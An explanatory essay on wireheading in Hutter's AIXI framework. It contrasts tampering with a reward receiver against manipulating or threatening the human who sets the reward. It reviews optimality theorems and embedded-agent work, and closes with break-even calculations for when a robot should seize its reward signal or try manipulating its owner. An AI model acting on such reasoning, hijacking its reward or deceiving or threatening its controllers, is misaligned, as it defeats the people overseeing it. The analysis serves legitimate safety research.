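# Wireheading when humans control the reward: what Hutter's AIXI framework does and does not settle

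## What are wireheading and AIXI?

Wireheading means raising one's own reward by acting on the process that produces it, without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. The word goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s, and AI researchers now use it for artificial agents that learn from a numerical reward. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of such an agent. AIXI has unlimited computing power, starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, and chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. Because it has no practical limits, AIXI is a good test case for whether a very capable agent will earn its reward by doing what the human who controls it wants, or get the reward some other way.

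### The rats and the word

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds, at McGill University, wanted to know whether rats would seek or avoid electrical stimulation of a region in the midbrain. One electrode missed its target. Thompson (1999), in the memoir *James Olds*, recounts how Olds gave that rat brief shocks with a hand-held button and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. By stimulating the rat's brain after each step in the right direction, Olds could soon steer it to almost any spot in the box. He then tested the stimulation against food by putting a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms, and stimulating its brain halfway down the right arm. The rat stopped at that point every time and never went on to the food.

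Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, published the discovery, by which time the rats controlled the switch themselves. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a box with a pedal that closed the circuit to the rat's electrode. With no current in the wire, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, more or less by accident, and about five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, they often pressed it some 5,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. In another box, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get more stimulation, and well-fed rats put up with far more pain in their feet for it than hungry rats did for food. The effect depended on where the electrode was. Rats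 with electrodes further forward, in the telencephalon, slowed down considerably when they had access all day.

The button and the pedal delivered the same kind of reward. While Olds held the button, the rat learned whatever behavior he chose to reward. Once the rat had the pedal, all it had left to learn was to press the pedal. Much of the worry about artificial agents is that a capable one could take control of its reward from the people who administer it.

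The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word in a 1969 novella, for people addicted to current from a brain implant. Programmers have also used it for colleagues who work on network hardware, a sense that probably comes from the slang for a brain-stimulation addict, according to the entry for *wirehead* in a hackers' dictionary. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, connects the rats with artificial agents, but cautions that mammal brains do not fit the mathematical definition of an agent, even if their reward signals play a similar role. The connection to AIXI is quite direct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes programmers who reward AIXI by pressing a button whenever it does something they like, and argues that AIXI would use its intelligence to get control of the button, since that brings in more reward than working out what the programmers want.

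### How AIXI works

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards rather than worked examples. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes the agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The environment is everything outside the agent, including any human who sets the reward, and $r_k$ is the number the agent receives, whatever produced it.

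The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, $a_1 o_1 r_1 a_2 o_2 r_2 \dots$, and AIXI keeps all of it. Many simpler methods assume that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to the future. AIXI does not assume this, so its environment may be, for example, a person who remembers something the agent did a thousand cycles ago and reacts to it now.

An agent with an exact model of its environment could calculate the best action. AIXI has no such model, so it considers every computer program that could be generating its percepts. Each program $q$ takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards as output. AIXI combines these programs in a "universal mixture", where a program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit program counts eight times as much as a 23-bit one. (The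 weight is the chance that fair coin flips would spell out the program, an idea Hutter took from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction.) AIXI learns only by eliminating programs whose output contradicts the history. The remaining programs, in proportion to their weights, make up its belief about the world.

The weighted sum over all these candidates is the universal mixture, and the usual symbol for it is $\xi$. Many papers write it with probability distributions in place of programs:

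$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $e$ is a percept, $\nu$ runs over all computable environments (technically a slightly larger class), and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. After each new percept, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every environment by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, so environments that predicted the percept well gain weight and the rest lose it. The method learns fast, at least when it only has to predict and not act. For that case, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound under which Solomonoff's method makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$ errors if a predictor that already knows the source makes $E$. The mixture predicts the reward in the same way as it predicts the camera image.

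**Expectimax.** The second half of AIXI turns this belief into action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which in slightly shorter notation comes to this:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_k + \dots + r_m\big]\; W(a_{1:m},\, e_{1:m})$$

Here $m$ is the last cycle that counts. The formula is easiest to read from the right. $W$ is the combined weight of all programs $q$ that answer the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$, where each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. These programs reproduce the history so far and then produce one possible future up to cycle $m$. The square bracket is the total reward the agent would receive in that future. The calculation then works backwards from the final cycle. Each $\sum$ averages over the possible percepts, which the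 agent cannot choose, and each $\max$ picks the best action. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action with the highest result. This alternation of averaging and maximising is the expectimax rule. Chess programs do something similar, but they assume the opponent will make the most damaging reply instead of taking an average.

Under this formula, the agent chooses the action that leads to the most reward up to cycle $m$, averaged over everything that might happen. Simple explanations of the past count for more in the average than complicated ones, and the calculation assumes that the agent will make all its later choices the same way. The bracket contains only rewards, so a task the designer had in mind can enter the formula only through the rewards the agent receives.

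The horizon is the number of future cycles whose rewards the agent counts, and it can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose a robot receives an average reward of 0.8 per cycle for doing its task, but could instead spend five cycles with no reward to reach a switch that gives it 1 per cycle from then on. Over 10 cycles, the task yields 8 and the switch 5, while over 100 cycles the task yields 80 and the switch 95. The totals are equal at 25 cycles. If a failed attempt would leave the robot with no reward at all, then over 100 cycles it should try for the switch only if it is at least about 84 per cent sure that the switch works.

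The alternative to a fixed cut-off is discounting, which multiplies later rewards by smaller and smaller factors, most commonly $\gamma^i$ for a reward $i$ cycles ahead, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. A discounting agent has no last cycle, but it has an effective horizon, the number of cycles after which only a negligible share of the total weight remains. With 1 per cent as the threshold, the effective horizon is 44 cycles for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Hutter regarded the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. He considered letting it grow in proportion to the agent's age, reasoning that people of age $k$ seldom plan more than about $k$ years ahead, but he favoured a discount whose effective horizon grows faster than any computable function, which makes AIXI extremely farsighted.

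AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no computer can run it. Its rule uses every program that fits the history, and no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually print something and which will run forever without output. Leike and Hutter asked whether AIXI is at least limit computable, meaning that some program could print a series of guesses at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. By default it is not, partly because two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting a tie is harder than choosing between unequal actions. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best value is limit computable, given a suitable definition of value. Programmers have built working approximations for restricted kinds of environment, and one learned to play Pac-Man and tic-tac-toe without being given the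 rules.

### Two routes to unearned reward

Suppose a household robot chooses its actions roughly as AIXI does. Every evening its owner looks round the flat and types a score between 0 and 1 into a handset, which sends the score by radio to a receiver inside the robot. The receiver passes it to the robot's program as the reward. The owner is the controller, the human who decides the agent's reward. Apart from tidying the flat, the robot has two ways to raise its score.

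One is signal tampering, in which the robot interferes with the equipment that delivers its reward. It bridges two contacts in its receiver so that it reads 1 whatever the input, or it takes the handset and enters the score itself. The flat stays just as untidy, and the owner's opinion of it no longer affects the reward.

The other is influencing the controller. The robot pushes the laundry under the bed just before the inspection, argues the owner into lower standards, or stands in the doorway until a 1 arrives. It might even get a more generous relative to take over the scoring. In each case, the handset, the radio link and the receiver work correctly.

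*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduces notation that makes this difference precise. The human emits an inner reward $\check r$, and the agent receives $r = d(\check r)$, where the function $d$ represents any change to the reward on its way to the agent. Bridging the contacts in the receiver makes $d$ return 1 for every input, whereas frightening the owner changes $\check r$ and leaves $d$ alone. A device that compared the score sent with the score received would therefore detect the altered receiver but not the intimidation.

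Some authors use the word wireheading only for tampering with the equipment. The wider use, which includes manipulating the person who sets the reward, makes sense when that person is a human owner, because the owner's judgement is as much a part of the process that produces the reward as the radio link is. Hutter also listed manipulating or threatening a teacher among his questions about a robot with an AIXI brain, separately from hacking the reward system.

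A badly specified reward is a different problem from wireheading. If a floor sensor rewards a robot for a clear floor and the robot throws the toys out of the window, the sensor is working as designed, but the design doesn't capture what the owner intended. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) therefore argues that describing the task more carefully will not prevent wireheading, and that the agent must be unable to gain control of its reward.

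*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University, demonstrates signal tampering in a browser. Aslanides built small versions of AIXI and its relatives and put them in grid mazes, where the agent normally searches for a dispenser, a tile that gives reward with some fixed probability. For the wireheading demonstration, he added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors, after which every percept carries a reward equal to the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six cycles ahead. It explores as usual until the new tile is within six steps, then gives up on the dispenser and goes straight to that tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action now yields the maximum reward.

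A horizon of six is ample for a reward that large, since one cycle of it exceeds anything the dispenser could ever give. The agent also heads for the tile before it has ever stood on it, so its model of the maze must already include what the tile does. The demonstration therefore bears on how a reward-maximiser plans once it knows of such an opportunity, but not on whether it would discover one unaided. The dispenser also gives reward by a fixed rule, so there is no controller for the agent to deceive or threaten.

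## Where is the human in Hutter's framework?

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two programs that exchange symbols. The only asymmetry is that part of the environment's output counts as reward. Hutter's reason for this is that humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round". He adds that the environment can also learn from the agent, but doesn't have to.

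The controller is part of the environment, with no mathematical distinction between it and the rest. In much of reinforcement learning, the reward is a separate function that assigns a number to each state of the world. The counterpart in Hutter's framework would be a rule that produces the reward from the whole history. When a person gives the reward, that rule is the person's judgement. In a footnote to his 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter calls it very convenient to merge the rule into the probability distribution for the environment. The agent then faces a single unknown, $\nu$, which covers the furniture, the radio link and the owner's standards.

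Hutter and his student Shane Legg knew that this was a simplification. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they say that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state, and that a more accurate framework would have a separate "goal system" to interpret it. They still include this system in the environment because that is enough for their purposes. They also warn that the framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards, since a perfect agent would give itself the maximum, and they compare this to people taking drugs. But AIXI's universal mixture includes environments in which one action permanently sets the reward to its maximum. The agent's control over its reward therefore depends on its environment, and no axiom limits it. A separate goal system wouldn't change this if it were a person the agent could reach.

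The quantity that AIXI maximises is the value of a policy, where a policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. With discounting, the value of $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is

$$V_\nu^{\pi} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\, r_t\Big], \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the weight on the reward in cycle $t$, and the expectation is over the histories that $\pi$ and $\nu$ produce together. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value does too. The environment affects the value only through the probabilities of the rewards.

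### Three flats with the same rewards

In this version of the household robot example, a button replaces the handset. The robot receives a reward of 1 on an evening when the button goes down and 0 otherwise. In each of three flats, the robot gets 0 on the first evening and 1 on every evening after that.

In the first flat, the robot learns to tidy up, and the owner looks round, likes what she sees and presses the button. In the second, the robot learns to push everything under the bed, and the owner presses the button because she mistakenly thinks the flat is tidy. In the third, the robot puts a paperweight on the button, so the owner's opinion no longer affects the reward. With $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, the first evening carries a tenth of the total weight, so the value is 0.9 in all three flats.

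AIXI can tell these flats apart because its camera shows different things in each, but the difference affects its choice only by helping it predict future rewards. Suppose that one flat offers both tidying and the paperweight, and that the owner of a tidy flat forgets to press the button one evening in twenty. Tidying is then worth 0.95. The paperweight presses the button every evening, but it might slip off, and the offended owner would then never press the button again. With the same discounting, the paperweight is the better choice if the chance of a slip is below about 0.5 per cent per evening. An owner who checks the button often can raise that chance enough to make tidying the better choice, but the robot's objective stays the same.

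Hutter's framework does not distinguish between controllers whose differences never affect what the agent perceives. Formally, an environment is an assignment of probabilities to percepts for every sequence of actions. Suppose two owners would press the button on exactly the same occasions, one because she is satisfied and the other because she is afraid of the robot, and the robot's sensors could never reveal the difference. In Hutter's framework, these are the same environment. He models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, each with a private work tape that the other cannot read. The owner's intention is somewhere on the environment's private tape, and the agent sees only the symbols the environment outputs.

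### What the optimality theorems guarantee

In 2003 Hutter said he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could solve or learn problems significantly faster. This was his main claim, and he supported it with several theorems. The theorems all compare policies by value as defined above, so they concern the reward the agent receives.

The first is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter's proof for AIXI takes a few lines. The value of a policy in the universal mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

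$$V_\xi^{\pi} = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

No policy can beat AIXI in one environment without losing to it in another, because its weighted average would then be higher than AIXI's, which is the highest by definition. Hutter also proved a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, which limits how much another policy can gain in some environments relative to its losses in others. If a policy does worse than AIXI in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most the loss multiplied by the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. That ratio is 1,024 if the second environment takes ten more bits to describe, so the limit is loose for complicated environments.

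Neither proof depends on where the rewards come from. A robot that always left the button alone would earn less reward than AIXI in flats where it is safe to hold the button down with a paperweight. That is a failing by the theorem's standard, which does not include the owner's satisfaction.

A second, more demanding property is self-optimisation. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per cycle approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the policy that maximises value in a mixture over that class. Self-optimising policies exist for the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, roughly those in which the agent can always get back to any state, so that no mistake is permanent.

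An agent that knows its environment from the start is an awkward standard for a controller, because it also knows exactly how to get at the button. If tidying earns 0.95 per evening and holding the button down with a secure paperweight earns 1, a self-optimising robot's average reward must approach 1, and only the paperweight makes that possible. Where the theorem applies, it comes close to proving that the robot in this example will end up tampering.

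The self-optimising result does not apply to everything AIXI might face. Hutter gives a counterexample with two environments. In one, choosing action 1 in the first cycle leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever, and action 0 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. In the other, the actions are swapped. If an agent does not know which environment it is in, either choice could leave it with a reward of 0 for ever. No policy is self-optimising for a class that contains both environments, and AIXI's class of all computable environments contains both.

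The third result concerns intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

The sum runs over computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. AIXI has the highest possible score, as expected, because the measure was developed from AIXI's equations. The "goal" in the definition is whatever makes the environment give reward. In a flat where the robot can reach the button, holding it down therefore achieves the goal, and a robot that overlooks this option scores lower.

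Twelve years after Hutter's claim, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) undermined most of it. The paper showed that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. Suppose another policy does better than policy $\pi$ in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it does not. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, so it does not match or beat $\pi$ in every environment. The 2015 proof covered deterministic policies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to all policies.

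The other problem is the choice of programming language. A program's length, and so its weight in the mixture, depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy $\pi$ and small number $\varepsilon$, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. They then give this environment a large weight in a new mixture, which they call a dogmatic prior. While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so the threat's weight stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and disobeying is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI therefore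 follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the machine that produces the dogmatic prior needs at most seven extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one.

Legg-Hutter intelligence therefore depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another, and with some machines a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

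A dogmatic prior could protect the controller in some cases. If $\pi$ is a policy of honest tidying, the theorem implies that AIXI will not touch the button, because it expects any deviation from $\pi$ to end all future reward. But the designer would have to specify $\pi$ in advance for every situation the robot might meet, and a designer who could do that would not need AIXI. The protection also lapses when expected reward falls below $\varepsilon$, so an owner who withheld all reward as a punishment might free the robot to deviate from $\pi$. The same construction would also make AIXI hold the button down if that were the policy chosen as $\pi$.

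AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but not of those it never tries, so a robot that never touches the button may stay wrong about it forever. The computer scientist Tor Lattimore added extra exploration in an agent called BayesExp, whose reward comes close to the optimum on average over time, whatever the machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where every action is equally bad and therefore optimal. BayesExp also has to try things it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and it would presumably try the button too.

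All this weakens the case that AIXI is sure to find the most rewarding course of action, and so the case that it is sure to tamper. But it does not help the controller, because an agent that fails to find the button due to a poor prior is still trying to maximise the number it receives.

### Inside and outside the agent

The private work tapes also prevent the environment from writing on the agent's tape, so it cannot alter the agent's program. This makes AIXI a dualistic agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

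The boundary between agent and environment runs around the agent's program, not the robot's casing. The receiver inside the robot is part of the environment because it affects the percepts that reach the program. The button, the owner's eyesight and the owner's fear of the robot are part of the environment for the same reason. AIXI can therefore represent both tampering with the signal through the equipment and influencing the human controller, despite its dualism.

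AIXI cannot represent its own program being damaged or edited. If someone smashes its processor, the closest match in its class of environments is a world that ignores its actions from then on, or one that stops sending percepts, which Leike and Hutter mention as a possible reading of death. Even then, the expectimax calculation assumes that the same maximising program makes every later choice. This omission matters for a robot that could overwrite the memory cell where it stores its reward, or that might let its owner reprogram it.

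Researchers have tried to repair this by building embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct attempt, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts, while joint AIXI uses one universal mixture, and so the same programs, to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. People generally assumed that this would fail, but hardly anyone had proved it.

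Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's mixture, which predicts the agent's actions as well as its rewards, can fail to learn even a simple environment. In their example, the agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as its reward. If an adversary chooses the actions, there is a sequence for which the probability the joint mixture assigns to the actual rewards shrinks towards zero. For ordinary AIXI's mixture, the corresponding probability stays above a fixed positive bound. In the joint mixture, a program can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well even if it predicts rewards poorly. With a standard rescaling that makes its probabilities add up to one, the joint mixture eventually learns any deterministic environment, even when the actions are adversarial. Whether this also holds for environments that involve chance is an open question. It is also unknown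 whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a damaging sequence of actions itself.

That test environment is the case Legg and Hutter warned about, in which the agent has complete control over its reward and can maximise it by always outputting 1. Wyeth and Hutter use it only as a prediction problem, and their theorems concern whether the agent can predict its percepts. The reward is still a number in the percept, and joint AIXI still maximises the sum of rewards. If it learned the environment's rule, it would output 1 like any other reward-maximiser.

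As described, the more elaborate embedded variants they survey don't change this either. Reflective AIXI has access to an oracle, so its class of environments can include machines as powerful as itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine both ideas in agents that predict their own actions in order to understand other agents. Two identical copies of such an agent cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the standard game-theoretic choice. Each copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and it cooperates because mutual cooperation brings it more reward than mutual defection. This scheme gives no special standing to a human who is quite unlike the agent and whose role is to decide its reward.

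Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use a graph of cause and effect to show how an embedded agent could wirehead. The agent's action is supposed to affect the state of the world, which determines the observation and the reward. In an embedded agent, the action may also directly affect the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, or the function that produces observations. If the designers base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, the agent may also tamper with those beliefs or with the rule that updates them. The agent has a motive to interfere only with things that affect its reward. When the reward depends directly on the state, for example, it gains nothing by faking its observations.

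Their definitions rest on these arrows:

- An agent is *dualistic* if its actions have no arrow to anything except the state. $\Pi_D(q)$ is its set of policies in environment $q$.
- An agent is *partially embedded* if it is not dualistic. Its set of policies is $\Pi_P(q)$.
- An environment is *non-simple* if neither set contains every possible policy.
- A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if $\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$ in every non-simple environment.
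- It is *strongly wirehead-vulnerable* if the two sets have no policy in common in any non-simple environment.

A wirehead-vulnerable agent behaves differently from one that has no access to its own parts. An ordinary wirehead-vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead and a strongly wirehead-vulnerable one always does, but Majha and colleagues don't know how to tell reliably which kind an agent is. They also tested four kinds of tampering in Aslanides's mazes, on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. Aslanides's original tile replaces the reward signal, and they added variants that replace the reward function, the observations or the observation function. Agents with a long enough planning horizon consistently went for the tile, while weaker ones sometimes missed it.

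Majha and colleagues classify AIXI as dualistic because, they say, it cannot influence its observations or rewards. This is hard to reconcile with Hutter's setup, where any action may affect the reward through the environment, and they accept that a capable approximation of AIXI would modify its reward signal. The discrepancy arises because their graph gives the reward signal its own node, so tampering appears as an extra arrow, whereas Hutter's single distribution $\nu$ includes both the paperweight and the tidy flat without distinguishing them.

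The graph includes a human only as the programmer who writes the reward function before the agent starts. By assumption, no human is involved after that. If one were, she would be part of the state, which covers everything in the world without its own node. A robot that bridges the contacts in its receiver would then be partially embedded, but one that frightens its owner into pressing the button would be acting only on the state, and Majha and colleagues hold that an agent that does only that is not wireheading. Giving the owner her own node would not be enough to fix this, because tidying the flat and threatening her both change what she does, so the graph would have the same arrows in both cases.

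## What did Hutter say about human-given reward, and does his argument hold?

Hutter discussed the human who sets the reward in a single paragraph near the end of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*; the same paragraph appears on pages 238–239 of his 2005 book. He predicted that an agent rewarded by humans may manipulate or threaten them. He also predicted that an agent with no humans to manipulate could hack its reward directly, but will probably resist because hacking is unlikely to help it survive. Hutter offered this survival argument only for agents with no manipulable human around, so it is not a general answer to wireheading.

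### The survival argument

The paragraph comes from a passage about robots, whose bodies can break. Hutter starts with a robot that people reward for doing its task well. If its hardware malfunctions, it does worse and gets less reward, so maximizing reward also involves maintaining itself. A flat battery is a harder case because the robot may work perfectly until the charge is almost gone, then stop and get zero reward from then on, with no time to learn from the mistake. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive, like the reflexes of animals.

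Hutter says that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He calls this a "general sociological problem" that successful AI will cause, and says it isn't specific to AIXI because any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, credits Hutter with raising the possibility that agents may corrupt the source of their rewards.

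Hutter is right that the ability to manipulate people isn't unique to AIXI. But an agent also needs a reason to manipulate them, and AIXI has one whenever manipulation yields more reward than honest work. An equally clever agent with a different objective might have no such reason.

Hutter's next argument concerns survival "in the absence of manipulable humans". He gives the example of a reward structure that serves survival, much as pleasure and pain do in animals. AIXI might then hack its reward feedback directly, but Hutter expects it to resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the catastrophic long-term consequences.

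The household robot has an owner, so the prediction about manipulation applies to it. Hutter gives no reason to think the robot would leave her alone. His reason for expecting an agent to leave its receiver alone applies only when no human controls the reward.

The argument has a gap even when the agent has no owner. AIXI maximises reward and values survival only as a means to it. If a hack raises the reward from 0.8 to 1 per step without affecting how long the agent lasts, AIXI should choose it. The argument works only if hacking shortens the agent's life by enough to cancel out the higher reward.

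Hutter later gave the argument in this stronger form in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He asks whether a pure reward-maximiser such as AIXI would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and answers "likely no", because the agent would die and its total reward would be small. In the same list, he asks whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward, and answers "likely yes". He evidently did not think AIXI's risk of death would protect the teachers.

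In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2012, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. He suggests rewarding it partly for its well-being, measured by battery level and physical condition, and partly through a teacher. He again answers "likely no" to the question about drugs, but cites a paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that reaches a less comforting conclusion. This time he doesn't answer the question about manipulating the teacher. He says that many of the answers probably depend on how the robot is brought up, and that some of the questions need rigorous study before anyone releases such a robot.

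Rewarding battery level doesn't by itself protect the signal. If the battery reading and the teacher's score reach the program through the same receiver, one bridge across the receiver's contacts overrides both.

### What Hutter denied, and what he said later

Hutter's published predictions are milder than one attributed to him. In a 2012 essay, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to realise, after discussions with people at Yudkowsky's institute, that AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button. When a forum user who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." He referred the user to *Can Intelligence Explode?* for his views.

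Yudkowsky accepted that he might have misremembered. But he also recalled Hutter responding to the concern by proposing a version of AIXI that discounts the future so steeply that it would just keep pressing its button, as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. A colleague had seemed to back up Yudkowsky's memory, but was in fact remembering a conversation with another researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber. What Hutter said in private remains unclear. In print, he had gone as far as "likely yes" on threatening teachers, and that answer did not mention killing them.

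Hutter discussed human-given reward again in a 2020 interview, *Marcus Hutter*, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said a human should train a household robot by giving the reward on the fly, punishing it when it does the dishes badly and rewarding it when it does them well. He expected this to work "reasonably well" as long as the robot stays below human level, except when the reward is badly chosen. In his example, a lift rewarded for short waits at its doors learns to pick people up and never let them out.

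Hutter said the method "becomes critical" at human level. He compared the robot to a child, who is fairly easy to control when small but responds less well to rewards when older.

The comparison with children fits his earlier view that superior intelligence brings the ability to manipulate people. But human level is only a rough guide to when these problems start. The agents in Aslanides's mazes tampered with their reward even though they were far below human level, and a robot that is bad at most things could still be good at making a flat look tidy. The comparison is also weak because children often come to care about things other than their parents' rewards as they grow up, while AIXI's objective never changes. If the rewards stop working on the robot, it is because it has found an easier way to get them.

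Hutter's later joint work is less optimistic about tampering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, describes reward hijacking as "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave" and proposes an agent with a short horizon as a remedy. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) return to the consequences of building superintelligent agents in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and the table of contents in *New intro textbook on AIXI* lists a chapter on AGI safety. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter and Orseau, still treats universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

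### When does hacking pay?

A simple example shows how much the survival argument depends on its assumptions. Suppose that honest work gives the robot a reward of 0.8 per step and that it plans 100 steps ahead, for a total of 80. A hack yields the maximum reward of 1 per step but kills the robot at step 20, for a total of 20, so the robot resists the hack, as Hutter predicted.

If the same hack killed the robot at step 90, it would be worth 90 and the robot would choose it. The break-even point is step 80. Suppose instead that hacking adds a constant chance of death at every step, and honest work carries no such risk. The robot should then resist when that chance is above about 0.47 per cent. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, this threshold falls to about 0.05 per cent, because there is more future reward to lose. A farsighted agent is therefore more careful about hacks that might kill it.

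A long horizon also makes it worthwhile to prepare a hack properly. Suppose that the robot can try to seize the signal, which takes 10 steps without reward. If the attempt succeeds, which has probability $q$, the robot then gets 1 per step. If it fails, the robot gets nothing for the rest of the period. The attempt is worth $90q$ over 100 steps, which beats 80 if $q$ is above 0.889. Over 1,000 steps it is worth $990q$, which beats 800 if $q$ is above 0.808. In general, with honest reward $r$ per step, a horizon of $m$ steps and a cost of $c$ steps, the robot should try if

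$$q > \frac{r\,m}{m-c}$$

As the horizon grows, the threshold falls towards $r$, here 0.8, but never below it. So a robot that stands to lose everything will not take a chance below $r$, however far ahead it plans.

That changes if failure isn't final. Suppose that after a failed attempt the robot simply goes back to work at 0.8 per step:

| If the attempt fails | Required $q$, 100 steps | Required $q$, 1,000 steps |
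|---|---|---|
| The robot gets no more reward | 0.889 | 0.808 |
| The robot returns to honest work | 0.444 | 0.040 |

If the robot has 1,000 steps left and can return to its job after a failed attempt to take control of the reward signal, it should make an attempt that has a 5 per cent chance of success. In this example, the punishment for failure provides most of the signal's protection.

This matters most for influencing the controller. A robot caught tampering with its receiver may well be taken out of use, but one whose flattery doesn't work will probably just carry on tidying. Many ways of manipulating a person take little effort to try and can be passed off as innocent. They belong in the bottom row of the table, and some would not even use up the 10 steps. Hutter's two answers in *Can Intelligence Explode?* therefore make sense together, because tampering may carry a risk of death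 that much manipulation does not.

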